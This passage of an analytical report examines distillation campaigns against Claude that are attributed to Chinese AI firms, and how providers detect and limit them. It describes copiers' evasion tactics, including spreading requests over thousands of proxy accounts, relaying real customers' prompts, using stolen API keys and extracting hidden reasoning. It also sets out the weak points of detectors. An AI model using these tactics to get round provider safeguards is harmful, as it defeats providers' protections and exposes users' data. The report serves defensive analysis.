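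Real prompts are valuable because they are hard to invent. A programmer's session may include a half-finished codebase, a vague request and a change of mind. A model asked to make up such a session will usually produce something neater. Real prompts also match what the copier's customers want, unlike a collection of public questions.

Relayed requests are also much harder for a provider to recognise, because they lack the repetitive structure that Anthropic described in February as a hallmark of copying. Each one describes a real person's problem in that person's own words. The text may contain nothing unusual, in which case the provider has to look at the accounts that sent it.

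*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, distinguishes between relying on Claude to answer customers and relying on Claude's answers to train a model. A company might relay requests only because Claude gives better replies or its own servers are full. If Moonshot's ten-day rate was typical, relayed requests made up about 12% of its 23 million exchanges. Anthropic counts all 23 million as distillation, although it says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the relayed ones.

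SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries, such as third-party applications, that logged their users' conversations. SenseTime didn't have to send Claude any requests to get these transcripts, so Anthropic's traffic contained no campaign to detect.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges with the models. That is a reasonable guess, but reselling American models in China could also be a business in its own right.

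Relaying requests to Claude this way exposed users' data to a company they had not chosen. DeepSeek relayed live login details for a Russian government database, and Xiaomi's traffic contained personal and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying. Blocking these accounts can also interrupt the work of people who do not know they are using Claude.

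### Campaigns follow new releases

Anthropic detected MiniMax's February campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A copier can easily change teachers because its prompts, filters and training code stay the same. It only has to collect the replies again, as s1 did when it kept its questions and replaced every solution. A provider should therefore expect copying from the first day of a release, before it has learned what normal use of the new model looks like. A sudden move to the new model is only weak evidence of copying, since many honest customers do the same.

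Copiers also time their requests around their own releases. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against MiniMax's public product plans, and Zhipu collected its security data just before the release of GLM 5.3. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial, extended the trial, and sent most of its requests to Claude just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather sessions from foreign developers. The timing is consistent with that, but companies often launch models with free trials, and Xiaomi may have decided only later to reuse the sessions.

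### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies whose models were targeted or from the US government, and Anthropic has not published the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, pointed out at the time that the post appeared while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for stricter controls, and shortly before the expected release of DeepSeek V4.

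The number of exchanges is probably the most reliable part of these disclosures, because a provider records every request it serves. Identifying who sent them is harder. For the February campaigns, Anthropic relied on network addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence that people at those companies were involved, but weaker evidence for each company's exact total, since several companies can use the same network of resellers. One group of accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

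Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on 24 June that Anthropic had told US senators in a letter about nearly 29 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between April and June. By September the figure was 151 million for May to July. The additional 122 million exchanges would have taken about 41 days at the campaign's peak rate, but only 37 days remained between Constantin's report and the end of July. Either the count in the letter stopped some weeks before the letter became public, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Both explanations are plausible, and neither would mean that the larger figure is wrong.

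A provider normally can't see how its answers are used, so claims about training involve more inference. Some copiers made their purpose easier to identify by using Claude to build their systems. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs, which would have shown Anthropic directly what the data was for. Where a company only collected answers, Anthropic has to infer the purpose from their content and timing.

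The advisory partly supports Anthropic's account. Both name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI. Only the agencies accuse StepFun, and only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) also reports the agencies' claim that Zhipu extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as from Claude Opus. The agencies evidently had sources beyond Anthropic's own records, but these may have been other American AI companies with the same interests as Anthropic.

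### Dates in the advisory

The advisory's details are not entirely dependable. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve models for R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but of these, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before the original R1 came out. OpenAI has not sold a model under that last name, so the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini.

Later versions of R1 and V3 account for some of the other models but not all of them. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, reported that DeepSeek updated its flagship model two weeks after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. That would have left very little time to collect GPT-5's answers and train on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late for "mid-2025". DeepSeek could have used both models for V3.2, which it finished later that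 year, but then the agencies' "mid-2025" date would be wrong.

The agencies also do not mention OpenAI's o1, the model that would matter most to the original R1. R1 became famous for its long reasoning. Unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4o, o1 was trained to reason that way, and it was available from late 2024. DeepSeek may well have used GPT-4o's answers for other parts of R1's training, but the advisory gives no reason to think that R1's reasoning came from the models on its list.

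Moonshot's Kimi K3 presents a similar problem. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of large-scale copying. In July he accused Moonshot in particular of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, said that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

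Xian's interval is probably too short. Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates the announcement of K3 to 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot could not have pre-trained a model of K3's size in that time, but it could have added a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers. MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting from a new model. Fable could therefore have made a small contribution to K3, but it is very unlikely to have been the basis of the model.

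### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. 林 reports that Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the September report, and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

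The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The article also notes that the agencies provided no evidence. That is largely right about the published advisory, which contains specific allegations but no logs or samples that an outsider could check. The reported replies are also general and do not dispute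 any particular campaign or count.

Chinese commentators have mostly attacked the motive behind the accusations. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later. Liu Wei, of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued in September that Washington treats commercial competition as a security threat to justify more sanctions. Both could be right about American motives even if every exchange took place as Anthropic describes. Shen found AI experts on X who objected that a model's output isn't copyrighted, but that objection concerns whether copying is theft, not whether Moonshot did it.

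The charge of a double standard has more substance. China's commerce ministry says many American companies have used Chinese models for distillation, though Chen and Li's account of the statement includes no company names. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic distils its own models, and Elon Musk has acknowledged that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But the permissions differ. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and, as 林 notes, expressly allows others to train models on its outputs, so American companies that do this have permission. Google's terms forbid unauthorised distillation from Gemini, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

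## Recognising requests meant to train another model

Anthropic's February disclosure includes an approximation of a prompt the company had seen repeatedly. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". A bank or a market-research firm could send the same prompt. Anthropic recognised the copying from the large number of variants, all aimed at one narrow skill. Each account may still look normal, because if 50,000 variants are spread evenly across 500 accounts, each account sends only 100.

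CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who sends them, which network they come from, and how the sender behaves over time. Evidence about identity and networks mainly helps a provider link accounts. Resellers can disguise both, but they have to leave the prompt readable because the model needs it to answer. A provider that no longer knows who its customers are can still study what they ask and how they behave.

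### Signs of copying

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of such requests: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content of the kind most valuable for training. Repetition exposed the largest known campaign, Alibaba's. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) notes that its 151 million exchanges came through more than 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic linked because they all used one fixed prompt. Each account averaged about 470 exchanges a day, so a simple volume check might have found many of them too.

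Narrowness is easy to measure. Suppose a provider sorts an account's requests into topics and finds a share $p_i$ in topic $i$. The Shannon entropy of these shares is zero when every request falls in one topic, and it grows as the requests spread out. Its exponential gives an effective number of topics:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

An account that uses 20 topics equally scores exactly 20. If 90% of its requests fall in one topic and the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining 19, the score is

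$$\exp\left(-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{19}\right) \approx 1.9.$$

However, an airline's refund assistant, with 90% of its requests about refunds, also scores 1.9. Most business applications do one job, so a provider will find far more honest customers than copiers with low scores. A high score doesn't rule out copying either, since Moonshot's February campaign ranged from data analysis to computer vision. The score also depends on how the provider defines its topics. A programming tool looks narrow if software is a single topic, but may look broad if the provider divides software into 50 topics.

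The same measure is more useful when applied to the types of question within a topic. The airline's customers ask a few questions constantly and others hardly ever. Suppose there are 50 types of question, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The effective number of types is then about 24. A copier who follows published practice removes near-duplicates and, like the s1 team, picks a field at random before picking a question, which pushes the score towards 50. Someone collecting training data may therefore cover a narrow range of topics but spread their questions unusually evenly within a topic. Someone running a benchmark can show the same pattern, since benchmark designers also try to cover a field evenly.

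An account's behaviour over time can separate some of the remaining cases. A new business usually starts small, its traffic follows its customers' working day, and people complain or rephrase when an answer is wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, and throughput on the scale of a large company. None of these signs is conclusive, because an honest company may open an account to process a backlog of a million documents overnight.

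The useful signs depend on what the copier wants from the model. The last column below is partly inferred from how the training methods work, since providers have published few details.

| Purpose | Typical requests | Honest customers who send them | What may tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers | Hard questions in one field, with long replies | Tutoring services, researchers | Even coverage, few repeats, no follow-up questions |
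| Writing tasks | Problems with answer keys, tests or rubrics | Teachers, publishers, software testers | Far more tasks than people could use, all in a form that a program can score |
| Grading | One rubric applied to many attempts | Companies testing products, exam boards | Groups of attempts at the same task that improve steadily over days |
| Cleaning data | Long passages to judge or lightly edit | Publishers, data teams | Passages that the provider's own model wrote |

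Grading requests probably give the clearest sign that someone is training another model. A student model's attempts at a task arrive in groups and get better from one pass to the next. A company grading its own chatbot would also send many attempts under one rubric, but their quality would tend to jump with each new version and stay flat in between. To see the difference, a provider has to track the same rubric across many requests.

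Requests to clean captured text can be easier to recognise if the provider keeps a record of its model's replies. When Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude for cleaning, Anthropic could in principle have compared the text with what Claude had written earlier. This check would not work for text from another company's model.

Requests for training tasks stand out when they combine large scale with machine-readable scoring. Volume alone is weak evidence, and teachers ask for problems with answer keys every day, but a teacher with 30 pupils has no use for 20,000 problems that each come with a test program.

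### Classifiers on single requests

A classifier for this purpose is a model that reads one request, sometimes with the reply, and estimates the probability that the request is meant to help copy a model. Developers train these classifiers on examples from known copying campaigns and from ordinary traffic. They choose a score above which the classifier blocks the request or alerts staff. A lower cut-off catches more copying but also blocks or flags more legitimate requests.

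Most copying requests contain little that a classifier can use to identify them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), which compares defences that alter a model's output, assumes that a provider cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one, and does not test query detection. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician and a copier may both ask for the steps of a proof, and if they send the same words, a better classifier won't be able to tell the requests apart.

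Classifiers do better with requests that honest customers seldom have a reason to make. The main example is an attempt to draw out the model's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic has built classifiers specifically to detect. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October account of its defences, says that the company's two-stage classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This is close to that of the safeguard that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier request classifier, aimed at a different kind of misuse, refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%, which made it hard to deploy. The 0.38% includes requests that the classifier was right to refuse, so it is only roughly comparable to a false-positive rate.

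Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Those methods also include changes to how customers can access reasoning and stricter limits on accounts that keep trying, so the figure doesn't show what the classifier achieves alone. It is also weak evidence of how well the methods limit requests for grading and task writing. A copier who wants a score out of ten doesn't need Claude's hidden reasoning, so a classifier trained to protect that reasoning would have no basis for flagging the request.

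### Judging requests in groups

Features that are weak evidence in a single request can still identify a copier when a provider counts them across many requests. For example, a demand for step-by-step working might appear in 30% of ordinary programming requests and 40% of a copier's. Seeing it in one request barely changes the odds that the request came from a copier. But in a batch of 1,500 requests, ordinary traffic would contain about 450 such demands, with a standard deviation of about 18, and a copier's would contain about 600. That gap is more than eight standard deviations, so chance would almost never produce it.

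Batch-level detection judges a group of related requests together. The calculation that supports it assumes that ordinary requests are independent of one another, but they often aren't, because one application may send the same kind of request thousands of times. Much of the research since 2019 has run into some form of this problem.

Early methods examined the query history of a single account. In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues presented PRADA, a method for image classifiers. It measured the distance between each image a customer sent and the most similar earlier one, and raised an alarm when those distances no longer followed a bell-shaped distribution. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection to catch attempts to fool image classifiers. It also stored each customer's past queries, and looked for runs of near-copies.

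PRADA works badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran it in its original form on language-model requests. It flagged ordinary users' streams slightly more often than attackers' (51.6% versus 49.0%).

Their own detector compares a whole batch of requests with past ordinary traffic. An encoder first turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. A function $k$, called a kernel, then scores the similarity of any two requests, with 1 for identical ones and values near 0 for distant ones. For a batch $X$ and a reference batch $Y$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

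$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The first two terms measure how alike requests are within each batch, and the third measures how alike they are across the two. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. Liu and colleagues compared many pairs of ordinary batches to learn how large the result gets by chance, then set the alarm at the 95th percentile, which required no examples of copying.

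The detector was tested on fourteen pairings of ordinary requests with requests from published extraction methods, in batches of 1,500. It flagged every batch that contained only copying requests, 93.7% of those with one copying request in ten, and 59.0% of those with one in twenty. It also flagged 0.3% of the ordinary batches. PRADA, adapted to the same conditions, flagged 77.8%, 25.4% and 18.9% of the three kinds of batch with copying requests, and 7.3% of the ordinary batches. The new detector worked much better on larger batches. In a test on five of the pairings with one copying request in twenty, it flagged 1.2% of batches of 100 requests and 74.4% of batches of 1,500.

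These results are probably better than a provider would get with real traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary batches at random from the same collection as the reference traffic, so the batches differed from it only by chance. In real traffic, topics change from week to week, and groups of honest customers do similar things at the same time, such as when hundreds of students do the same homework. Khilar ran the MMD test on whole weeks of WildChat, a public log of real conversations with chatbots. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test raised them in 11.6% and caught 60% of simulated campaigns that sent problems from a maths dataset.

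Khilar's alternative looks for accounts that are unusual in the same way. It summarises each account's topics, compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and discounts how narrow each account is, so that only what the accounts share counts. It then scores the most coherent group against the groups in past weeks. Khilar fixed all the settings in advance and tested three versions of the detector on 17 weeks not used in the design. They caught the maths campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none in earlier weeks.

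These detectors, however, recognise coordination on a topic. In the design weeks, one of them caught 93% of campaigns based on a narrow set of maths problems and 1% of those based on the broad Alpaca instructions. When a simulated group of honest users ran a maths benchmark from three or ten accounts, the same detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying.

Better statistics cannot remove this confusion. Khilar proves that if an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, a detector with false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks can catch the campaign at most

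$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of the time. Suppose harmless benchmark runs of this kind turn up in one week out of five, and the provider tolerates a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. It will then catch at most 5% of the campaigns that resemble them. A copier who relays real customers' requests may come close to this limit. Khilar notes that the relayed requests in Anthropic's September report came through 5,380 accounts, at about six per account per day.

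Where some difference remains, a provider can wait for more evidence. The best possible test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average, where $\alpha$ is the allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm and $D$ is the KL divergence between the detector's weekly scores with and without the campaign. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $D = 0.5$, that is about nine weeks, and halving $D$ doubles the wait. The copier keeps collecting answers in the meantime. In one of Khilar's tests, a strict rule with $\alpha = 1\%$ took three weeks to detect the maths campaign. By then, the copied answers had improved a small student model's score on a maths test by 12.7 points, four-fifths of what it gained from 10,000 queries.

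The campaigns that escaped every detector taught the student at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign of the same size. This is somewhat reassuring, but Khilar tested only one very small student and scored it straight after fine-tuning. The Oxford experiments showed that later reinforcement learning can close much of such a gap. Khilar also found, as did Liu and colleagues, that detectors can fail badly once copying traffic gets into the history used to set their thresholds, so a provider should keep a vetted reference sample that it doesn't update automatically.

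The largest obstacle is scale. The simulated copiers made up between 14 and 50% of the accounts in each group that Khilar tested. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector had both a tolerable false-alarm rate and a useful chance of detection. Fifty copying accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. A provider therefore cannot find campaigns just by running such a test on all its traffic. It first needs another reason to pick out a group, such as a shared template or payment method, and can then test whether the group's requests are more alike than chance would explain.

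### Timing

The times at which requests arrive can also show that accounts belong together, even if their content is unremarkable. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, considers eight programs that share forty accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends the next one through another account. At any moment about eight accounts are busy. Forty independent people who were each active a fifth of the time would also keep eight accounts busy on average, but the number would vary, typically between five and eleven. The comparison comes down to a ratio,

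$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)},$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress. For independent accounts $R$ is about 1, and for accounts that take turns it falls towards 0.

Khilar added eleven artificial pools of accounts to a log of real traffic from an AI service, and the detectors identified the pattern in ten. They flagged at most 4% of random groups of accounts. But a legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over several of its own accounts produces the same pattern as a copying campaign. A provider can use timing to detect that the same software controls a group of accounts, but it must examine the requests to learn what the software is for.

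Google and Anthropic each caught a campaign while it was still running, so Javaheri and colleagues' suspicion that providers' batch-level detection has so far worked only in hindsight seems too pessimistic as a general claim. According to 许, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation by October, some less than two hours after they began. But detecting a campaign while it is running helps only if the copier doesn't yet have enough data, and MiniMax had made millions of exchanges by the time Anthropic disclosed MiniMax's campaign.

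### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector that is right about nearly every account can still be wrong about most of those it flags, because copiers are rare. Take a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns, and a detector that catches 90% of those. If $b$ is the share of accounts that copy, $d$ the share of copiers caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate among honest accounts, the share of alarms that are correct is

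$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

| False-alarm rate | Copying accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 49,975 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 82% |

Catching more copiers hardly improves the share of correct alarms in the first row, which would rise only from 8% to 9% if the detector found all 5,000. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, so a difference of a fraction of a percentage point in that rate between two published detectors can matter more than their headline accuracy.

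The effect of the rate also depends on whether it applies to requests or accounts. 许 gives Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% for the classifier that blocks requests, whereas Khilar's paper on timing applies it to account bans. If 0.1% of honest accounts were banned, the middle row would apply, and about 10,000 innocent customers would lose access. If the rate applies to requests, a company that sends 1,000 a day could expect one wrong flag a day, and a provider that banned accounts at the first flag would lose its busiest honest customers soonest. In practice, errors also cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a firm whose work resembles copying would see them constantly.

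A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If two independent tests each had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and each caught 90% of copiers, and the provider acted only when both flagged an account, it would flag 4,050 copying accounts and about 250 honest ones. The share of correct alarms would rise from 8% to 94%. However, independent tests are hard to find. A benchmark company would trigger both a test for narrow topics and a test for repeated templates for the same reason. Checking payment details or the customer's business would add more information than another analysis of the same prompts.

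Human review is the other remedy, and the time it takes depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At 20 minutes per alarm, the 54,475 alarms in the first row would take about 18,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for ten people. The 5,500 alarms in the last row would take one person about a year.

### Customers flagged by mistake

The people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those whose honest work looks most like copying. Someone who builds a benchmark sends thousands of difficult questions that cover a field evenly, with no follow-up. Academics who compare models may send the same set of questions to several versions as soon as each is released. A company that uses a model to grade its own chatbot sends one rubric with thousands of different replies, and a publisher of maths textbooks asks for problems with answer keys. Many of these customers help the public learn how good and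 how safe the models are, so a provider that drives them away also loses independent scrutiny.

Since 24 September 2026, according to 许, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay and get no answer.

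Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators reviewing suspicious activity, identifying who is behind it where they can, and banning the accounts involved. People could hardly examine tens of thousands of accounts that closely, especially when some bans come within two hours, so software probably decides many cases. That makes appeals more important. In an appeal, a benchmark builder can point to published work, and a company can show the product it is testing. Someone copying the model can also invent a product, but keeping up a convincing story is much harder for hundreds of accounts than for one.

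A customer appealing a flag needs to know what caused it, but a detailed explanation would show copiers what to change. As a compromise, the provider can ask what the work is for without revealing its measurements, and slow the account down while someone checks. Successful appeals would also help the provider estimate its false-alarm rate, but the estimate would be biased because some honest customers will move to a competitor instead of appealing, and some copiers will appeal. Reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts in depth would give a better estimate.

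Batch-level detection also requires a provider to keep and compare information about every user's queries, including those of the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Khilar warns in *The Limits of Query Monitoring* that pooling all users' queries can create new ways for private information to leak, and recommends human review before any enforcement. A provider can store numerical summaries instead of the text, but summaries detailed enough to reveal copying may also reveal a good deal about a customer's business.

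Privacy promises limit what developers can see. CNAS explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, their requests go to Amazon, which guarantees that it doesn't share inputs or outputs with the companies that make the models. Anthropic may therefore be unable to run its own detectors on that traffic, and Amazon, which also offers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, has less reason to look for copying. Honest business customers value this guarantee because it keeps their prompts away from a developer that might compete with them.

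## Limiting campaigns spread over many accounts

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 a day, the operators could have sent the same traffic through 6,000 accounts. To make a campaign harder to run, a provider has to limit something that the copier can't multiply as easily as accounts.

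### Why a cap per account does little

The number of accounts a copier needs equals its daily exchanges divided by the daily cap per account. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network, a service that resells access to models, that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A network of that size could carry Alibaba's peak traffic with 150 exchanges per account per day, so only a cap below 150 would slow it. But a programmer whose coding agent makes 40 requests per task would reach 150 during the fourth task of the day.

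Several campaigns were spread much more thinly than Alibaba's.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, June | 3 million | 273 | 10 | up to 1,100 |
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

Zhipu's figure is an upper limit because Anthropic does not say whether all 3 million exchanges came through the 273 accounts. A cap might have hindered Zhipu, but one loose enough for honest customers would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot, whose accounts each sent fewer requests than a person might in one afternoon.

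Banning accounts is more effective, but only if it happens quickly. Replacing banned accounts raises the cost of each exchange by the cost of an account divided by the number of exchanges it completes. Suppose an account costs $5 to set up and sends 500 exchanges a day. If it lasts 30 days, it adds 0.03 cents to each exchange. If the provider bans it after two hours, it adds 12 cents, about half the 25 cents that a 10,000-token answer costs at the price assumed earlier. If the provider raised the cost of an account to $50, an account banned after two hours would add $1.20 to each exchange, but one that lasted 30 days would still add only a third of a cent.

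So far, bans do not seem to have hurt the copiers much. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that copiers replaced banned accounts within hours, and calls private defences a form of triage. CNAS found a large reseller that lists bans among its ordinary operating expenses.

### Limits on groups of accounts

A provider can also set one limit for all the accounts it believes belong together. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. In February it linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

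The benefit of a shared limit depends on how many of the accounts the provider can link. Suppose a copier sends 3 million exchanges a day through 6,000 accounts, and the provider limits the linked accounts to a combined 50,000 a day. If it has linked 70% of the accounts, the other 1,800 can still send 900,000, so the campaign's total falls to 950,000 a day, about a third of its former size. If it has linked 95%, the total falls to 200,000, so linking the last few accounts is worth a lot of effort.

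Accounts held in reserve are the hardest to find because they have sent few requests or none, so the provider can only check their registration and payment details. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Limits on a group of accounts can harm people who aren't copying the model. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so limiting the whole network would have slowed those customers too. Some of them break the provider's rules by buying from an unauthorised reseller, but others don't know where their requests go. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software send requests, so a company whose key was stolen may be grouped with these accounts and lose service because of someone else's traffic.

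Accounts at an honest organisation can also look like a coordinated group. For example, thousands of students may share one university's network and payment card. Limiting linked accounts is therefore a better first response than banning them. A limit immediately reduces how much data a copier can collect, and if the accounts were linked by mistake, it slows customers down temporarily without cutting off their access.

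### Limits on grading and task writing

A provider could restrict the uses that matter most for reinforcement learning, such as grading and task writing. Anthropic's September description of its defences includes no separate limit on these uses, and designing one is harder than it seems.

Limiting how often anyone can apply the same rubric would block some legitimate testing without stopping a copier who writes a separate rubric for every task. In the training run described earlier, with 50,000 tasks and 24 attempts at each, such a copier would use each rubric only 24 times. A company that tests its customer-service chatbot may apply one rubric to 10,000 replies.

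A limit on total grading would work better if it covered linked accounts together. At 20,000 grades a day, the 1.2 million grades in that run would take 60 days. The copier would have to leave expensive chips idle while waiting for grades, or use another judge.

Task writing is much less sensitive to delay. At 1,000 tasks a day, the copier would need 50 days to collect the full set but could start well before training. With 100 accounts, each would request ten tasks a day, about as many as a conscientious teacher might. A limit low enough to slow the copier would affect schools and publishers first.

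A provider can exempt honest customers who grade in bulk, such as benchmark builders, after they explain their work. Explaining takes them time, and requiring it gives the provider some control over who may evaluate models at scale, including its own models.

### Identity checks and new accounts

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, they can require the user to verify their identity. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. In February, it also tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because proxy networks exploited those routes most often. Such programmes usually exist to help people with little money or unusual needs, who now face stricter checks.

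An identity check is still much better for honest customers than a ban. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, banning every flagged account would shut out about 10,000 honest customers. If the provider asked for identification instead and 90% supplied it, about 1,000 would lose access. Some of those would lack suitable documents or have good reason not to give them to an AI company. The provider would also have to protect a large store of identity documents from theft.

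Identity checks make accounts harder to open, which hinders a copier who needs thousands of them. They do not stop requests made with a stolen key, because the key's owner is a real customer who would pass. Company checks can also miss copiers. MiniMax's reseller, for example, operates through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, so a provider would have to find out who owns a business as well as whether it exists.

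A provider can also give new accounts less access and increase it as they build a record. Suppose each account may send 50 requests a day in its first week, and the allowance doubles weekly until it reaches 800. An account banned after one week will have sent at most 350 requests, compared with 5,600 under a flat limit of 800 a day, so the copier needs sixteen times as many accounts to send the same number of requests. If accounts survive for eight weeks, the copier needs only 1.6 times as many. Like a cap, a gradual allowance is useful mainly to a provider that detects copying early.

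Restrictions on new accounts can also apply to particular features. Since the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic has prevented new API accounts from editing earlier parts of certain conversations, to protect the model's hidden reasoning. Most new customers would hardly notice this. A low volume limit is more disruptive, because a start-up may get most of its first month's traffic on the day it launches. The provider could let such a customer skip the waiting period if it verifies its business or pays a deposit.

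### Contract terms

Contract terms give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they cannot block a request. They work best on companies that have something to lose. A business that values its access will probably not train a rival model if the contract forbids it, and a cloud company or reseller with a direct contract can agree to check its customers.

Terms of service do little to restrain someone who has already lied to get an account. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets customers restrict requests to models whose developers permit distillation. CNAS points out that customers have to turn this setting on, so it helps people who want to follow the rules but doesn't stop anyone else.

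Lawsuits are slow and hard to enforce abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A provider suing a proxy network would face the same problem, although this service generated abusive images and was not accused of copying a model.

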